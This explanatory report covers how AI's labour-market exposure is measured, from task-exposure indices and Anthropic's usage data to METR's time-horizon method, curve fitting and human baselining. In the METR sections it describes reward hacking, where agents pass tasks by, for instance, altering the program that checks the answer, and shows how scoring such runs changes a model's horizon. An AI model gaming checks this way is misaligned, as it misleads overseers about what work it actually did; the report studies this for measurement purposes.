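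Tyna Eloundou, Sam Manning, Pamela Mishkin and Daniel Rock (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, asked a more practical question about language models, the AI systems that read and write text. Could a worker with a language model finish the task in half the time or less, at the same quality? Raters chose one of three labels. E1 means that the language model alone is enough, E2 means that it would be enough with extra software built around it, and E0 means neither. A mechanic's letter confirming a quote would be E1. Looking up a boiler's past faults in the firm's service records would be E2, because somebody has to connect the model to the records. The main score for an occupation counts each E2 task as half:

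exposure = (E1 tasks + 0.5 × E2 tasks) / all tasks

An occupation with 20 tasks, of which 3 are E1 and 8 are E2, has an exposure of (3 + 4) / 20, or 35%, because each E2 task counts as half. Eloundou and her co-authors estimated that about 80% of US workers could see at least a tenth of their tasks affected.

The heating task gets E0, since a language model can't replace a valve. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga (2026) point out in *Measuring AI's Economic Reach* that this one physical step is enough to hide the diagnosis, which a language model could help with. They also see a problem with the human ratings, because people mostly rated general activities without knowing the occupation. Carrying out financial transactions, for example, means handling cash for a casino worker but sending order confirmations for an online merchant.

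### Which workers are most exposed?

| | What researchers compare | Result for the heating task | Most exposed workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne | expert opinion and nine ratings of the occupation | shares the occupation's probability | lower-paid |
| Webb | wording of tasks and AI patents | some exposure, mostly from the diagnosis | higher-paid |
| Felten and co-authors | AI applications and human abilities | shares the occupation's score, which dexterity lowers | higher-paid |
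| Eloundou and co-authors | time that a language model would save | none | higher-paid |

Frey and Osborne's choice of ratings explains much of the disagreement over whether low-paid or well-paid jobs are more exposed. They assumed that originality, persuasion and negotiation would be hard for computers, and well-paid jobs tend to need more of these. Cashiers and clerks need less, so they came out as high risk. Felten and his co-authors linked abilities to applications such as reading comprehension, and many of the same well-paid jobs depend on reading and reasoning. The same ability could therefore lower a lawyer's estimated risk in one study and raise her estimated exposure in the other.

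The scores by Eloundou and her co-authors are higher for office work for a simpler reason. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga looked for the rule that best reproduced the E0 (unexposed) labels in that study. The rule "Any task that involves the physical world is E0" matched 81.1% of the labels that GPT-4 had given, and taking cognitive complexity into account did not improve the match. So the line between exposed and unexposed tasks mostly separates desk work, which pays more on average, from physical work, and it reveals little about how hard the thinking is.

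More recent measures mostly agree on the broad pattern. Del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), in *AI and jobs*, compared several of them and found that they converge on high-wage jobs. They agree less on the details. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga cite a comparison by the Budget Lab at Yale of seven measures, in which agreement was weakest among the most exposed occupations. Yet Eckhardt and Goldschlag found similar effects on the labour market with each of five measures. These findings are compatible because a few misplaced occupations make little difference when a study compares broad groups of workers, though they matter to a government choosing ten occupations for retraining.

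A high exposure score also does not show whether a worker should worry. Autor and Thompson criticize economists in their lecture for habitually equating exposure with job loss. The accounting clerks in their own study lost many tasks but ended up better paid.

### Tasks that are easy or hard to learn

AI can help a lot with one exposed task and very little with another. Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) therefore divides exposed tasks by how a machine could learn them. In an easy-to-learn task, success is easy to measure and there is a simple link between the action and the result, as in boiling an egg. In a hard-to-learn task, the right action depends on many details of the situation and there is no objective measure of success, as in finding the cause of a persistent cough. A machine can still learn hard tasks by imitating people, but Acemoglu expects smaller gains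 there, because imitation gives the machine little basis for doing better than the people it copies.

A heating mechanic does both easy-to-learn and hard-to-learn tasks. Restarting a boiler after a known error code is easy to learn because it is clear whether the boiler has started. Working out why one bedroom is always cold is harder to learn because the cause may be the pipes, the insulation or doors that the family leaves open, and the mechanic may never hear whether the repair helped.

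Most evidence on how much time AI saves comes from simple tasks. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues call a task complex if it is demanding on at least three of four dimensions: the knowledge it requires, how clear its goal is, how much its parts depend on one another, and how much context it needs. By their count, more than 70% of experiments used simple, well-defined tasks. Economists who apply the gains from those experiments to every task exposed to AI will probably overestimate the total gain. Acemoglu first calculated that AI would raise total factor productivity, which is output per combined unit of labour and capital, by at most 0.66% over ten years, then lowered the figure to below 0.53% after allowing for hard-to-learn tasks.

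A complex task can still be easy to learn. A large computer program has many parts that depend on one another, but automated tests quickly show whether each part works. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga note that software developers built up this way of checking over decades, and that other professions could do the same, for instance with programs that check the citations in a legal filing. Such checks could make a task easier to learn without changing the work itself.

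### Separating thought, physical work and regulation

Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga think that exposure measures disagree because each one squeezes several obstacles into a single number. Their taxonomy, called CDR, rates each task on three ordinal scales instead:

| Level | Cognitive complexity (C) | Deployment difficulty (D) | Regulatory restrictions (R) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | what to do is obvious | entirely digital | none |
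| 1 | a manual could cover every step | sensing or moving around | customers or custom expect a professional |
| 2 | a manual can only guide the worker's judgement | handling objects in a controlled place | professional standards or liability |
| 3 | only a specialist can do it | handling objects in unpredictable places | a law restricts the task |
| 4 | the worker creates a method for others | sensing, moving and handling at once, under time pressure | the act requires a person, such as sworn testimony |

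They ask what it would take for AI to cut a worker's time on the task by at least half. Like Eloundou and her co-authors, they therefore measure whether AI can help workers rather than replace them. A law that only doctors may diagnose patients doesn't count as a full barrier if it lets doctors use AI when diagnosing.

Many O*NET tasks bundle several activities, so Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga split each task into the "detailed work activities" that O*NET links to it. This gave them 23,850 task-activity pairs in 923 occupations. The heating task becomes a diagnosis, scored C2 and D0, and a repair, scored C1 and D3. The repair takes less thought than the diagnosis but is much further from what machines can do, and a single score for the whole task would hide this difference.

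Three language models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, rated every pair. Each received a rulebook of about 5,200 words and a profile of the occupation, including its working conditions and any licence it requires. When they disagreed, each rated the pair again after receiving the others' reasoning, and the majority label was used. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga then weighted the ratings by the number of workers in each occupation and by an estimate of how those workers divide their time, based on O*NET's ratings.

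Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga estimate that 44.7% of US labour time goes on entirely digital tasks that need at most contextual judgement, which is level 2 on the cognitive scale. Excluding tasks that professional standards or laws restrict leaves 40.2% of labour time, which they consider within AI's cognitive reach and free of physical and regulatory barriers.

The paper's abstract describes 40.2% of labour time as within "current AI cognitive reach", but its timetable puts that full share about a year away. Only the 16.2% of labour time that needs no more than following a procedure is marked "now". The other 24 percentage points are tasks that need contextual judgement. The estimate also assumes that machines master the cognitive levels in order, so a machine that can handle judgement can handle all the procedural work below it.

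### Language models as raters

The three models disagreed most about the boundary between procedure and judgement. This boundary caused 47% of the disputes on the cognitive scale and affected 18% of all rated items. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga consider this harmless because AI can help with tasks on both sides. But their timetable puts the two sides a year apart, so the share of work that AI can speed up today depends on where the models draw the line.

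Three complete runs of the procedure on 420 test items agreed on 75% of ratings before the models exchanged their reasoning and on 91% afterwards. This agreement doesn't prove that the ratings are accurate, because the models were trained on similar internet text and may share the same mistakes, which a majority vote can't reveal. The models tend to overrate everything that people in prestigious jobs do, so the rulebook has to specify that a surgeon's dictation of notes should be rated only as dictation. They also lack the practical knowledge that people gain by doing a job.

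Licensing rules are another weak point, because they are often set out in state laws that web text covers thinly. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga had outside records for ten occupations that require professional certification but no state licence. The models found any such restriction in only four. Ten is a small sample, and the records have gaps, but the result gives little reason to trust the ratings of professional standards.

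Estimates of how many occupations are exposed to AI can vary widely with the language model used to score them. Michelle Yin's *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* (IZA World of Labor, 2026) describes a test in which she and her co-authors gave four models the same task descriptions. The share of occupations with "high direct exposure" to AI ranged from 14% to 51%, depending on the model. When the researchers combined the scores with local employment data, one model's scores predicted job losses and another's predicted job gains. Dominski and Lee (2025) also use language models to score occupations, so the problem affects more than one line of research.

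A detailed rulebook and a second round of rating probably narrow these gaps, but they can't correct the task descriptions, some of which are badly out of date. O*NET, for example, still lists darkroom work for photographers.

### What people ask an AI model to do

Records of what people already do with AI avoid some of this guesswork. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, publishes such records in its Economic Index. The January 2026 edition, *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2026), draws on data from one week in November 2025. The data consist of a million conversations from Claude's chat service and a million exchanges from its API, the interface businesses use to build Claude into their own software.

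Claude itself rated the transcripts. For each one it estimated how long a competent professional would need without AI, how long the work took with AI, how many years of schooling a person would need to understand the user's request, and whether Claude had completed the task successfully. These are the averages for the chat service and for two kinds of request:

| | All conversations | Software development | Personal life management |
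|---|---|---|---|
| Human time without AI | 3.1 hours | 3.3 hours | 1.8 hours |
| Human time with AI | 15.4 minutes | 15.8 minutes | 14.7 minutes |
| Schooling needed to understand the request | 12.2 years | 13.8 years | 9.1 years |
| Successful | 67% | 61% | 78% |

Success falls as tasks become more demanding, slightly when demand is measured by schooling and more steeply when it is measured by how long the task would take a person. Claude rated 70% of chat tasks as successful when the request needed less than a high-school education, and 66% when it needed a college education. In the API data, the success rate was around 60% for tasks of less than an hour and about 45% for tasks of five hours or more. In the line Appel and colleagues fitted to these data, success drops to 50% at 3.5 hours.

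In the chat data, the same line would not reach 50% until about 19 hours, a figure Appel and colleagues had to extrapolate. The difference may arise because chat users can correct Claude and work through a long task in short steps, whereas the API data contain only single requests and answers.

Years of schooling are a poor guide to difficulty because they describe how hard the request is to understand. A twelve-year-old can understand Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no cube is the sum of two smaller cubes and that the same holds for all higher powers, but mathematicians needed more than 350 years to prove it. Estimates of human time come closer to measuring difficulty, but they are one model's guesses. Appel and colleagues compared new ratings with a human researcher's on a small set of transcripts and claim only that the new ratings are directionally accurate.

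Economists have also used Claude's success rates to estimate how much of a worker's day it could handle. Suppose a job has three tasks, which take up 60%, 30% and 10% of the day. Claude succeeds 80% of the time on the first task and 50% of the time on the third, and nobody uses it for the second. People use Claude for two of the three tasks, or 67%, but its "effective coverage" of the job is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 53%. Data entry workers have one of the highest effective coverages of any occupation, even though people use Claude for only two of their nine tasks, because one of those two, entering data, takes up much of their day. Microbiologists have a lower effective coverage than the number of tasks Claude is used for would suggest, because they spend most of their time on hands-on laboratory work.

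Appel and colleagues estimated that AI would add 1.8 percentage points a year to US labour productivity growth for a decade. Multiplying the time saved on each task by Claude's success rate reduced the estimate to 1.2 points with the chat data and 1.0 with the API data.

People tend to bring Claude the parts of their jobs that require more schooling. Appel and colleagues trained a model to predict the schooling that each O*NET task requires, and the average was 13.2 years across the economy but 14.4 years for the tasks in Claude's data. If AI took over those tasks, travel agents would stop planning tours but still print tickets, while property managers would stop doing bookkeeping but still negotiate. Schooling differs from expertise in Autor and Thompson's sense. Their method rates connecting wires to a circuit breaker as highly expert, although the task ranks low on the schooling measure.

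### What usage data cannot show

Usage data can't show how Claude would do on tasks that people never bring to it. Suppose Claude would succeed on 40 out of 100 tasks. If users have a fair idea of what works, they might bring 50 tasks, including 35 of those 40. The success rate in the usage data would then be 70%, compared with 40% for all 100 tasks. Appel and colleagues make the same point about their own data. The 3.5-hour figure resembles a time horizon but isn't one, because users chose the tasks and Claude estimated how long they would take.

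A transcript also ends before anyone knows how useful the answer was. Claude may rate a computer program as a success because the user said thanks, but the program may fail a week later. A transcript can't show whether the conversation replaced any human work, either. Some conversations match the O*NET task of giving a lecture, for example, but the teacher presumably still has to give the lecture.

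Claude's users are not a representative sample of the workforce. Yin and Ogut (2026) took exposure measures based on observed users and adjusted them to match each occupation's share of US employment. This shrank the estimates by between 42% and 93%.

The mix of users can also change quickly. Anthropic's next edition (2026) analysed a week of usage from February 2026. PPC Land's *Experienced Claude users succeed 10% more and the gap is widening* reports that personal use had risen from 35% to 42% of conversations, and notes that Anthropic's Super Bowl advertisements had brought in many new users. The average wage for tasks brought to the chat service had slipped from $49.30 an hour in January 2025 to $47.90, mainly because more people were asking simple factual questions, not because Claude had become worse at well-paid work. A success rate also partly measures the skill of the person asking,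 as the article's title suggests.

Some economists combine usage data with the older theoretical scores. *Labor market impacts of AI* (Massenkoff and McCrory, 2026) uses a measure called "observed exposure", which counts tasks that a language model could speed up in theory and that also appear in Claude's usage data, giving more weight to automated use. In computing and mathematical occupations, 94% of tasks were feasible in theory, but Claude covered only 33%. Across occupations, the US government's projected job growth for 2024 to 2034 was 0.6 points lower for each extra 10 percentage points of observed exposure, while the theoretical score alone showed no such link. This is modest support for the measure, because the projections are themselves forecasts.

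Even usage data collected over a long period might not show AI improving, because people may give better models harder versions of the same O*NET tasks. A new model's success rate could then match or fall below the previous model's, although the new model can do more.

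## How is an AI system's time horizon calculated?

Testing every model on the same set of tasks can reveal progress that isn't visible in usage data. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit, maintains such a set and reports each model's result as a time horizon, usually for a success rate of 50% or 80%. A model with a 50% time horizon of one hour should succeed in about half of its attempts at tasks that take a skilled person an hour.

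### Building the tasks and timing people

Most of the tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, describes them as self-contained and well specified, with success criteria that a program can check. The suite METR used for most of 2026 has 228 tasks. Sixty-six are very short software tasks, which make it possible to measure weak models from before 2023. Another 157 come from HCAST, a larger and more varied collection, and five come from RE-Bench, whose tasks involve optimising machine-learning systems.

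A task also has to be one piece of work. METR counts 1,000 one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because 1,000 people could finish them in an hour. A typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each fix reveals a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones. In Wood's terms, a task's length should come from how its acts depend on one another, not from how many there are.

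METR estimates how long a task takes by paying people to attempt it and timing them. These people, called baseliners, are professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents, and METR asks them to work as fast as they can. The length of the task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, which for two times is the square root of their product. If one baseliner needs one hour and another needs four, METR treats the task as two hours long. The ordinary average would be 2.5 hours, because slow attempts raise it more.

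When METR has no successful attempt at a task, a researcher estimates the task's length, sometimes with an expert's help. In March 2026 a METR researcher found that about 80% of times from single attempts fell within a factor of three of the task's true length, and about 80% of estimates fell within a factor of four. A task estimated at eight hours could therefore easily be a two-hour task or a 32-hour one. Critics also dispute whose times METR should use and how it should treat failed attempts, but the method needs a single length for each task.

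### Running the agents

A model on its own only produces text, so METR connects it to a scaffold, a program that gives it tools and passes back the results. The researchers try out scaffolds on a small practice set of tasks and fix failures unrelated to the model's ability. They then start six independent runs on each task in a larger test set. Earlier evaluations used about eight runs per task, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. In each run, the model works through the task in many steps, with limits on time and on how much text it can process.

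The 1,000 or so runs should in theory take about a day, but an evaluation takes at least one to two weeks because the software that runs the tasks breaks down, some tasks need repair, and people have to check the results for cheating. This cheating is called reward hacking, and it happens when an agent gets a passing score without doing what the task asks, for instance by altering the program that checks the answer. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual reading to look for such runs. Several people then review each suspicious run and decide whether to change its score.

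### From pass rates to a curve

Each task now has a human time and, for each model, a share of runs that passed. The share tends to fall as the human time rises, though unevenly. METR summarises the pattern with a curve:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here t is the time a human takes to complete a task, p(t) is the predicted chance that the model succeeds, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and k sets how steeply that chance falls as t increases. When t equals h, t/h is 1 and so is any power of it, which makes p(t) one half.

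This is the same S-shaped curve as in the Rasch model, with k × (ln h − ln t) in place of ability minus difficulty. But METR sets the difficulty in advance, as the logarithm of human time, instead of inferring it from the results. Because the curve uses logarithms, going from one hour to two reduces the odds of success by the same factor as going from ten hours to twenty. Each doubling of the human time halves the odds if k is 1, and multiplies them by about 0.66 if k is 0.6.

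Take a model with a 50% horizon of 240 minutes. For an 80% chance of success, (t/240)^k has to equal 0.25, because 1/1.25 is 0.8. If k is 1, t is a quarter of 240 minutes, or 60 minutes. If k is 0.6, t/240 is 0.25^(1/0.6), or about 0.1, and the 80% horizon is only about 24 minutes. In general:

80% time horizon = h × 0.25^(1/k)

The same two curves give these chances of success for other lengths:

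| Human time | k = 1 | k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 94% | 84% |
| 1 hour | 80% | 70% |
| 4 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 16 hours | 20% | 30% |

Both models have the same 50% horizon, but the one with the lower k is less reliable on short tasks and more likely to complete long ones. Real models resemble the second column. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives Claude Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, the highest at the time, and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, about the same as older models. Those two horizons imply a k of about 0.58.

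A computer searches for the h and k that make the observed results most probable. Suppose an agent passes five of its six runs on a one-hour task. A curve that predicts an 80% chance of success there scores (5/6) × ln 0.8 + (1/6) × ln 0.2, or −0.45. A curve that predicts 50% scores ln 0.5, or −0.69, so the first curve fits this task better. The computer adds up the scores for all the tasks and keeps the curve with the highest total. When several tasks are variations on one theme, METR weights each by one over the square root of the number of tasks in the family, so a family of 16 counts four times as much as a single unrelated task instead of 16 times as much.

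METR also calculates a confidence interval, a range of horizons compatible with the data. It draws new samples from the results by randomly choosing task families, then tasks within them, then attempts at those tasks, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It fits a curve to each sample, and the spread of the horizons gives the interval. The interval often runs from half the estimated horizon to double it, because the suite has few tasks at any given length and a different selection could have suited the model better or worse.

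### What the number does not mean

A two-hour time horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works. METR reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks the agents complete, partly because they often write a program in one go and look up fewer things.

A 50% horizon also doesn't mean that the model has an even chance on every task of that length. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was initially 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. This matters when an agent can retry a task. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, six attempts would solve 98% of the tasks. With GPT-5's results, repeated attempts would leave about a third unsolved.

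The human baseliners don't know the project beforehand, so METR compares a two-hour task to what a new employee or a freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who already knows the code might need much less time. The tasks come from a few technical fields, and METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

Many employers would care more about the length of task at which a model succeeds 99% of the time. METR doesn't report this figure because estimating it would require many more tasks, most of them very short. A few broken tasks could also distort the estimate, because a perfect agent would fail 1% of the time if one task in 100 had a faulty checker.

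### Results from March 2025 to May 2026

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the method with a suite of 170 tasks. How long a task took humans strongly predicted whether a model would succeed at it, and models at the time passed almost all of the shortest tasks. The longest time horizon of any model had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and exponential growth fitted the data much better than linear growth.

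In January 2026, METR replaced this suite with Time Horizon 1.1 (METR, 2026), which has 228 tasks. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR measured 14 models again, and some results changed considerably. For example, GPT-5's horizon rose from 2 hours 17 minutes to 3 hours 34 minutes, although the model was the same. METR attributes most of the change to the new selection of tasks and to chance, and only a small part to the new software that runs the tests.

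| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 11 hours 59 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | tested March 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The first four values come from January 2026, before a correction that lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

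METR calculates a doubling time by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against release date for models near the frontier. Two models are enough for a rough estimate. Claude Opus 4.5 came out 273 days after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the horizon grew from 60 to 320 minutes, a factor of 5.3. That is about 2.4 doublings, or one every 113 days.

METR's estimate of how long the time horizon takes to double depends on the starting year of the trend. In January 2026, the estimate was 196 days for all models since 2019, 131 days for models since 2023, and 89 days for models since 2024. If these rates lasted, the horizon would grow nearly fourfold in a year at the slowest and 17-fold at the fastest. The estimate from the shortest period is the most relevant to the near future if progress has sped up, but it also uses the fewest models and relies most on the longest tasks, where the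 measurements are weakest.

### The correction of March 2026

On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curves. The software had subtracted a penalty that grew with the square of k from each curve's score. Statisticians often use such penalties, called regularisation, to stop a model from following noise too closely, but here the penalty made every curve flatter than the data warranted.

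A flatter curve raises the 50% horizon of a strong model. The suite has many tasks that such a model usually solves and few that it usually fails, so the data mostly determine the upper part of the curve. Suppose the data fix the curve at 80% for two-hour tasks. The curve then falls to 50% at eight hours if k is 1 and at 11.3 hours if k is 0.8, even though the model did no better on any task.

The corrected curves are still sensitive to failures on very easy tasks. If a curve predicts a 99.5% chance of success and the AI system fails, the curve scores ln 0.005, or −5.3, on that task, whereas a curve that predicts 50% scores −0.7. A few careless mistakes on one-minute tasks can therefore flatten the fitted curve and lengthen the 50% horizon. METR tested this by changing Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task under 15 minutes. This lowered its 50% horizon from 12 hours to nine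 and almost doubled its 80% horizon to more than two hours.

Other reasonable changes to the analysis also tend to lower the 50% horizons of recent models:

| Change to the analysis | Effect on the 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Use only the tasks that METR keeps private | Opus 4.6 falls from 11 h 59 min to 7 h 11 min |
| Use a curve with a different shape | recent models fall by up to 35% |
| Treat every task over eight hours as eight hours long | recent models fall by 10–15% |
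| Allow for noise in the human times | leading models fall by perhaps 30%, possibly by nothing or by 60% |

Anthropic told METR that it had not trained Opus 4.6 on any of the public tasks, though the first row could suggest otherwise. Most of the difference comes from RE-Bench, all of whose tasks are public. On one of them, Opus 4.5 failed every run and Opus 4.6 passed every run, and on three others the pass rate rose from 25–50% to 86–100%. METR notes that Opus 4.6 is particularly good at optimisation, which these tasks require. The model's skill is probably real, but a handful of tasks accounts for nearly five hours of its horizon.

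METR's researcher also tested how well each kind of curve predicted results on task families left out of the fitting. Curves with the same k for every model predicted best, so some of the apparent differences in reliability between models with similar 50% horizons may be noise.

### How METR scores cheating

How cheating is scored can affect the estimated horizon more than the shape of the curve does. METR's June 2026 post on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the runs in which the model cheated. METR did not consider these figures robust.

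A calculation shows how the results can differ so much. Suppose a model makes six attempts at a 16-hour task. It cheats on two, and of the other four it succeeds on two and fails on two. Suppose also that the model's curve has a k of 0.6 and passes exactly through its pass rate on this task.

| How METR treats the two cheating runs | Pass rate | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| As failures | 2 of 6 | 5 hours |
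| Left out | 2 of 4 | 16 hours |
| As successes | 4 of 6 | 51 hours |

A different result on two of the six runs changes the horizon tenfold, because the curve is so flat that a small change in the pass rate corresponds to a large change in human completion time.

Researchers can defend each choice, though for different purposes. Counting cheating as failure makes sense if we want to know how often the agent does the requested work. But the agent might have done some of those tasks honestly if the shortcut hadn't been there, so counting them as failures can understate its ability. If we leave the runs out, we assume that the agent would have done as well on them as on the others. If it cheats mainly when it is stuck, the remaining runs make it look better than it is. Counting cheating as success measures how often the agent passes the test, which is a different ability from doing the requested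 work.

The two higher figures for GPT-5.6 Sol are also far longer than any task in the suite. No task is longer than 30 hours, so a horizon of 71 hours is an extrapolation.

### The 16-hour ceiling

To measure a model's horizon, METR needs tasks that the model usually solves and tasks that it usually fails. By early 2026, the suite was running out of hard tasks. A METR staff member writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that the suite contained 19 software engineering tasks that METR estimates take people more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least sometimes and four reliably. Researchers call this saturation, meaning that the hardest tasks no longer separate the best systems from one another.

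Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports a central estimate of 12 hours for Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. The upper end is 5.5 times the central estimate, while the central estimate is about 2.4 times the lower end. The interval is lopsided because the model's failures on shorter tasks limit how low its horizon could plausibly be, but there are few long tasks to limit how high it could be. Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration in early 2026 may be real or a statistical artefact. David Rein, a METR researcher, warned on Twitter, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

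METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that most tasks in the original calculation took people eight hours or less, and that METR had to build much longer ones. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart on 8 May, it included a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current task suite. The model's entry of "at least 16 hours" is therefore a lower bound.

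Harder tasks are expensive to add. To time three successful attempts at a 40-hour task, METR has to pay skilled people for about 120 hours of work, or more if some give up. A two-hour task takes about six hours of paid work.

### The update of November 2026

On 20 November 2026 METR published new results from a longer task suite, known as TH2. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) covers both difficulty estimation and the timing of baseliners. TH2 still measures difficulty in human time. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, the update adds tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite. It also adds more open-ended tasks, including some that depend on judgement,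 where the models did worse.

The longer tasks let METR measure horizons beyond the old ceiling. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. It also gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months, which would mean tenfold growth in a year. These figures come from press reports of METR's results and are broadly consistent with the earlier chart. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours in February 2026, and a working week is about 40 hours. If GPT-6 Astra, released in September, has a horizon of 40 hours, the horizon doubled about every four months between the two models. But this comparison mixes two task suites, and the change of suite in January shows that a model's horizon can shift by more than half when only the tasks change.

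The lengths of the new tasks are also harder to verify. Timing people on week-long tasks is expensive, so METR relies more on estimates as the tasks get longer. If the factor of four from March also applies to these estimates, a task that METR estimates at 40 hours could plausibly take anywhere from 10 to 160. Random errors partly cancel out across many tasks, but a consistent tendency to overestimate would not, and it would raise every model's horizon.

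An error shared by all the human times affects the doubling time less than the horizons themselves. Suppose the best horizon rises from one hour to four hours in a year, doubling every six months. If every human time is twice as long as it should be, the true horizons are half an hour and two hours, which still gives a doubling every six months. ErnestScribbler (2026) found this pattern when re-analysing METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. An error as large as the typical difference between two people's speeds moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

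The doubling time would change if the error grew with the length of the task. Suppose METR's estimates of human times are accurate for one-hour tasks but twice as long as they should be for four-hour tasks. A measured rise in the horizon from one hour to four over 12 months would then really be a rise from one hour to two, and the doubling time would be 12 months instead of six. ErnestScribbler raises the related possibility that METR gave harder tasks to stronger baseliners, and has asked METR for the data needed to test it. Even if the human times were exact, successive doublings might not be equally hard for a machine. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) estimates that going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

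## How long does a task take a person, and which person?

METR measures a task's difficulty by how long people take to do it, but that time varies a lot from person to person. The programmer who wrote a piece of software may need ten minutes to fix a fault that would take an equally skilled newcomer two hours. To give a task a single human time, researchers have to choose whom to time, what those people know beforehand, which tools they use, how to pay them, and what to do when someone fails. These choices change the human times, and therefore the machines' time horizons.

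### Newcomers and maintainers

METR tested how much it matters that its baseliners don't know the project beforehand. It took issues (requests for a fix or a new feature) from one of its own code repositories and compared how long external baseliners and the code's regular maintainers took to resolve them. *Two red-team critiques of METR's research on long tasks*, a blog post about METR's 2025 paper, reports that the baseliners were 5 to 18 times slower. The AI models' results on these issues matched METR's other findings only when METR used the baseliners' times.

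Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of ten hours, measured by how long tasks take newcomers. If maintainers were 5 to 18 times faster on every task, its horizon measured by their times would be between 33 minutes and two hours.

The gap is probably smaller for most of METR's tasks, because METR designed them to need little background knowledge. The blog post argues that this design removes one of the advantages people have over models, since most programmers work on code they know, in a familiar setting, and probably benefit from that knowledge. It concludes that METR should time people who know the project, on tasks where such knowledge helps.

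Which person to time depends on the decision at stake. A firm that would otherwise hire a freelancer can learn something from a newcomer's time, but one that would otherwise ask its own maintainer needs the maintainer's time. METR's figures would make the AI look more useful to the second firm than it is.

Tools also affect how long a person takes. Baseliners often work in the agents' software environment, typing commands and editing text. AI agents usually work this way, but many programmers are faster with the editor they use every day, so giving people and agents identical tools can put the people at a disadvantage.

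For very long tasks, even the meaning of one person's time is unclear. Thomas Kwa, a main author of METR's original paper, points out that all the tasks are self-contained, whereas most projects that take people months require collaboration. A three-year horizon could mean that a model can replace someone who gets regular feedback from a manager, or someone who works entirely alone. Kwa thinks there is no right answer, because METR has no tasks in which the agent has to go back and forth with a person.

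### How pay affects the times

METR paid its baseliners $50 to $100 an hour, plus bonuses for finishing tasks quickly and successfully. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin finds it bizarre to pay people by the hour when the aim is to measure how long they take.

The bonuses make the incentives more complicated. Anyone who completed a task received half their hourly rate multiplied by the average time that all baseliners spent on it. The fastest person also received the full hourly rate multiplied by that average. Suppose three people complete a task in two, four and six hours, and each has an hourly rate of $80:

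| | First person | Second person | Third person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 2 hours | 4 hours | 6 hours |
| Hourly pay | $160 | $320 | $480 |
| Bonus for success | $160 | $160 | $160 |
| Bonus for being fastest | $320 | none | none |
| Total | $640 | $480 | $640 |
| Total per hour | $320 | $120 | $107 |

The fastest and the slowest person earn the same amount. Someone with other well-paid work would want to finish quickly, because that pays much more per hour. But someone who has a free day and doesn't expect to be the fastest earns more by taking longer. We can't tell from the pay scheme alone whether anyone did so. If they did, METR's human times are too long, and so are the models' horizons.

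The same scheme may encourage people to give up on hard tasks. A baseliner who is stuck after three hours still gets the hourly pay, and could move on to another task with a better chance of a bonus.

### What to do when someone gives up

If three baseliners complete a task in 2, 3 and 9 hours, METR takes the geometric mean (the cube root of 2 × 3 × 9), which is 3.8 hours. The arithmetic mean is 4.7 hours. Kwa estimates that using the arithmetic mean would raise METR's averages by about 25%.

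Now suppose that a fourth person worked for 8 hours and gave up. There are at least three ways to deal with this:

| Treatment of the fourth person | Length of the task |
|---|---|
| Leave the attempt out, as METR does | 3.8 hours |
| Pretend that the person finished after 8 hours | 4.6 hours |
| Assume only that the person needed more than 8 hours | about 5.2 hours |

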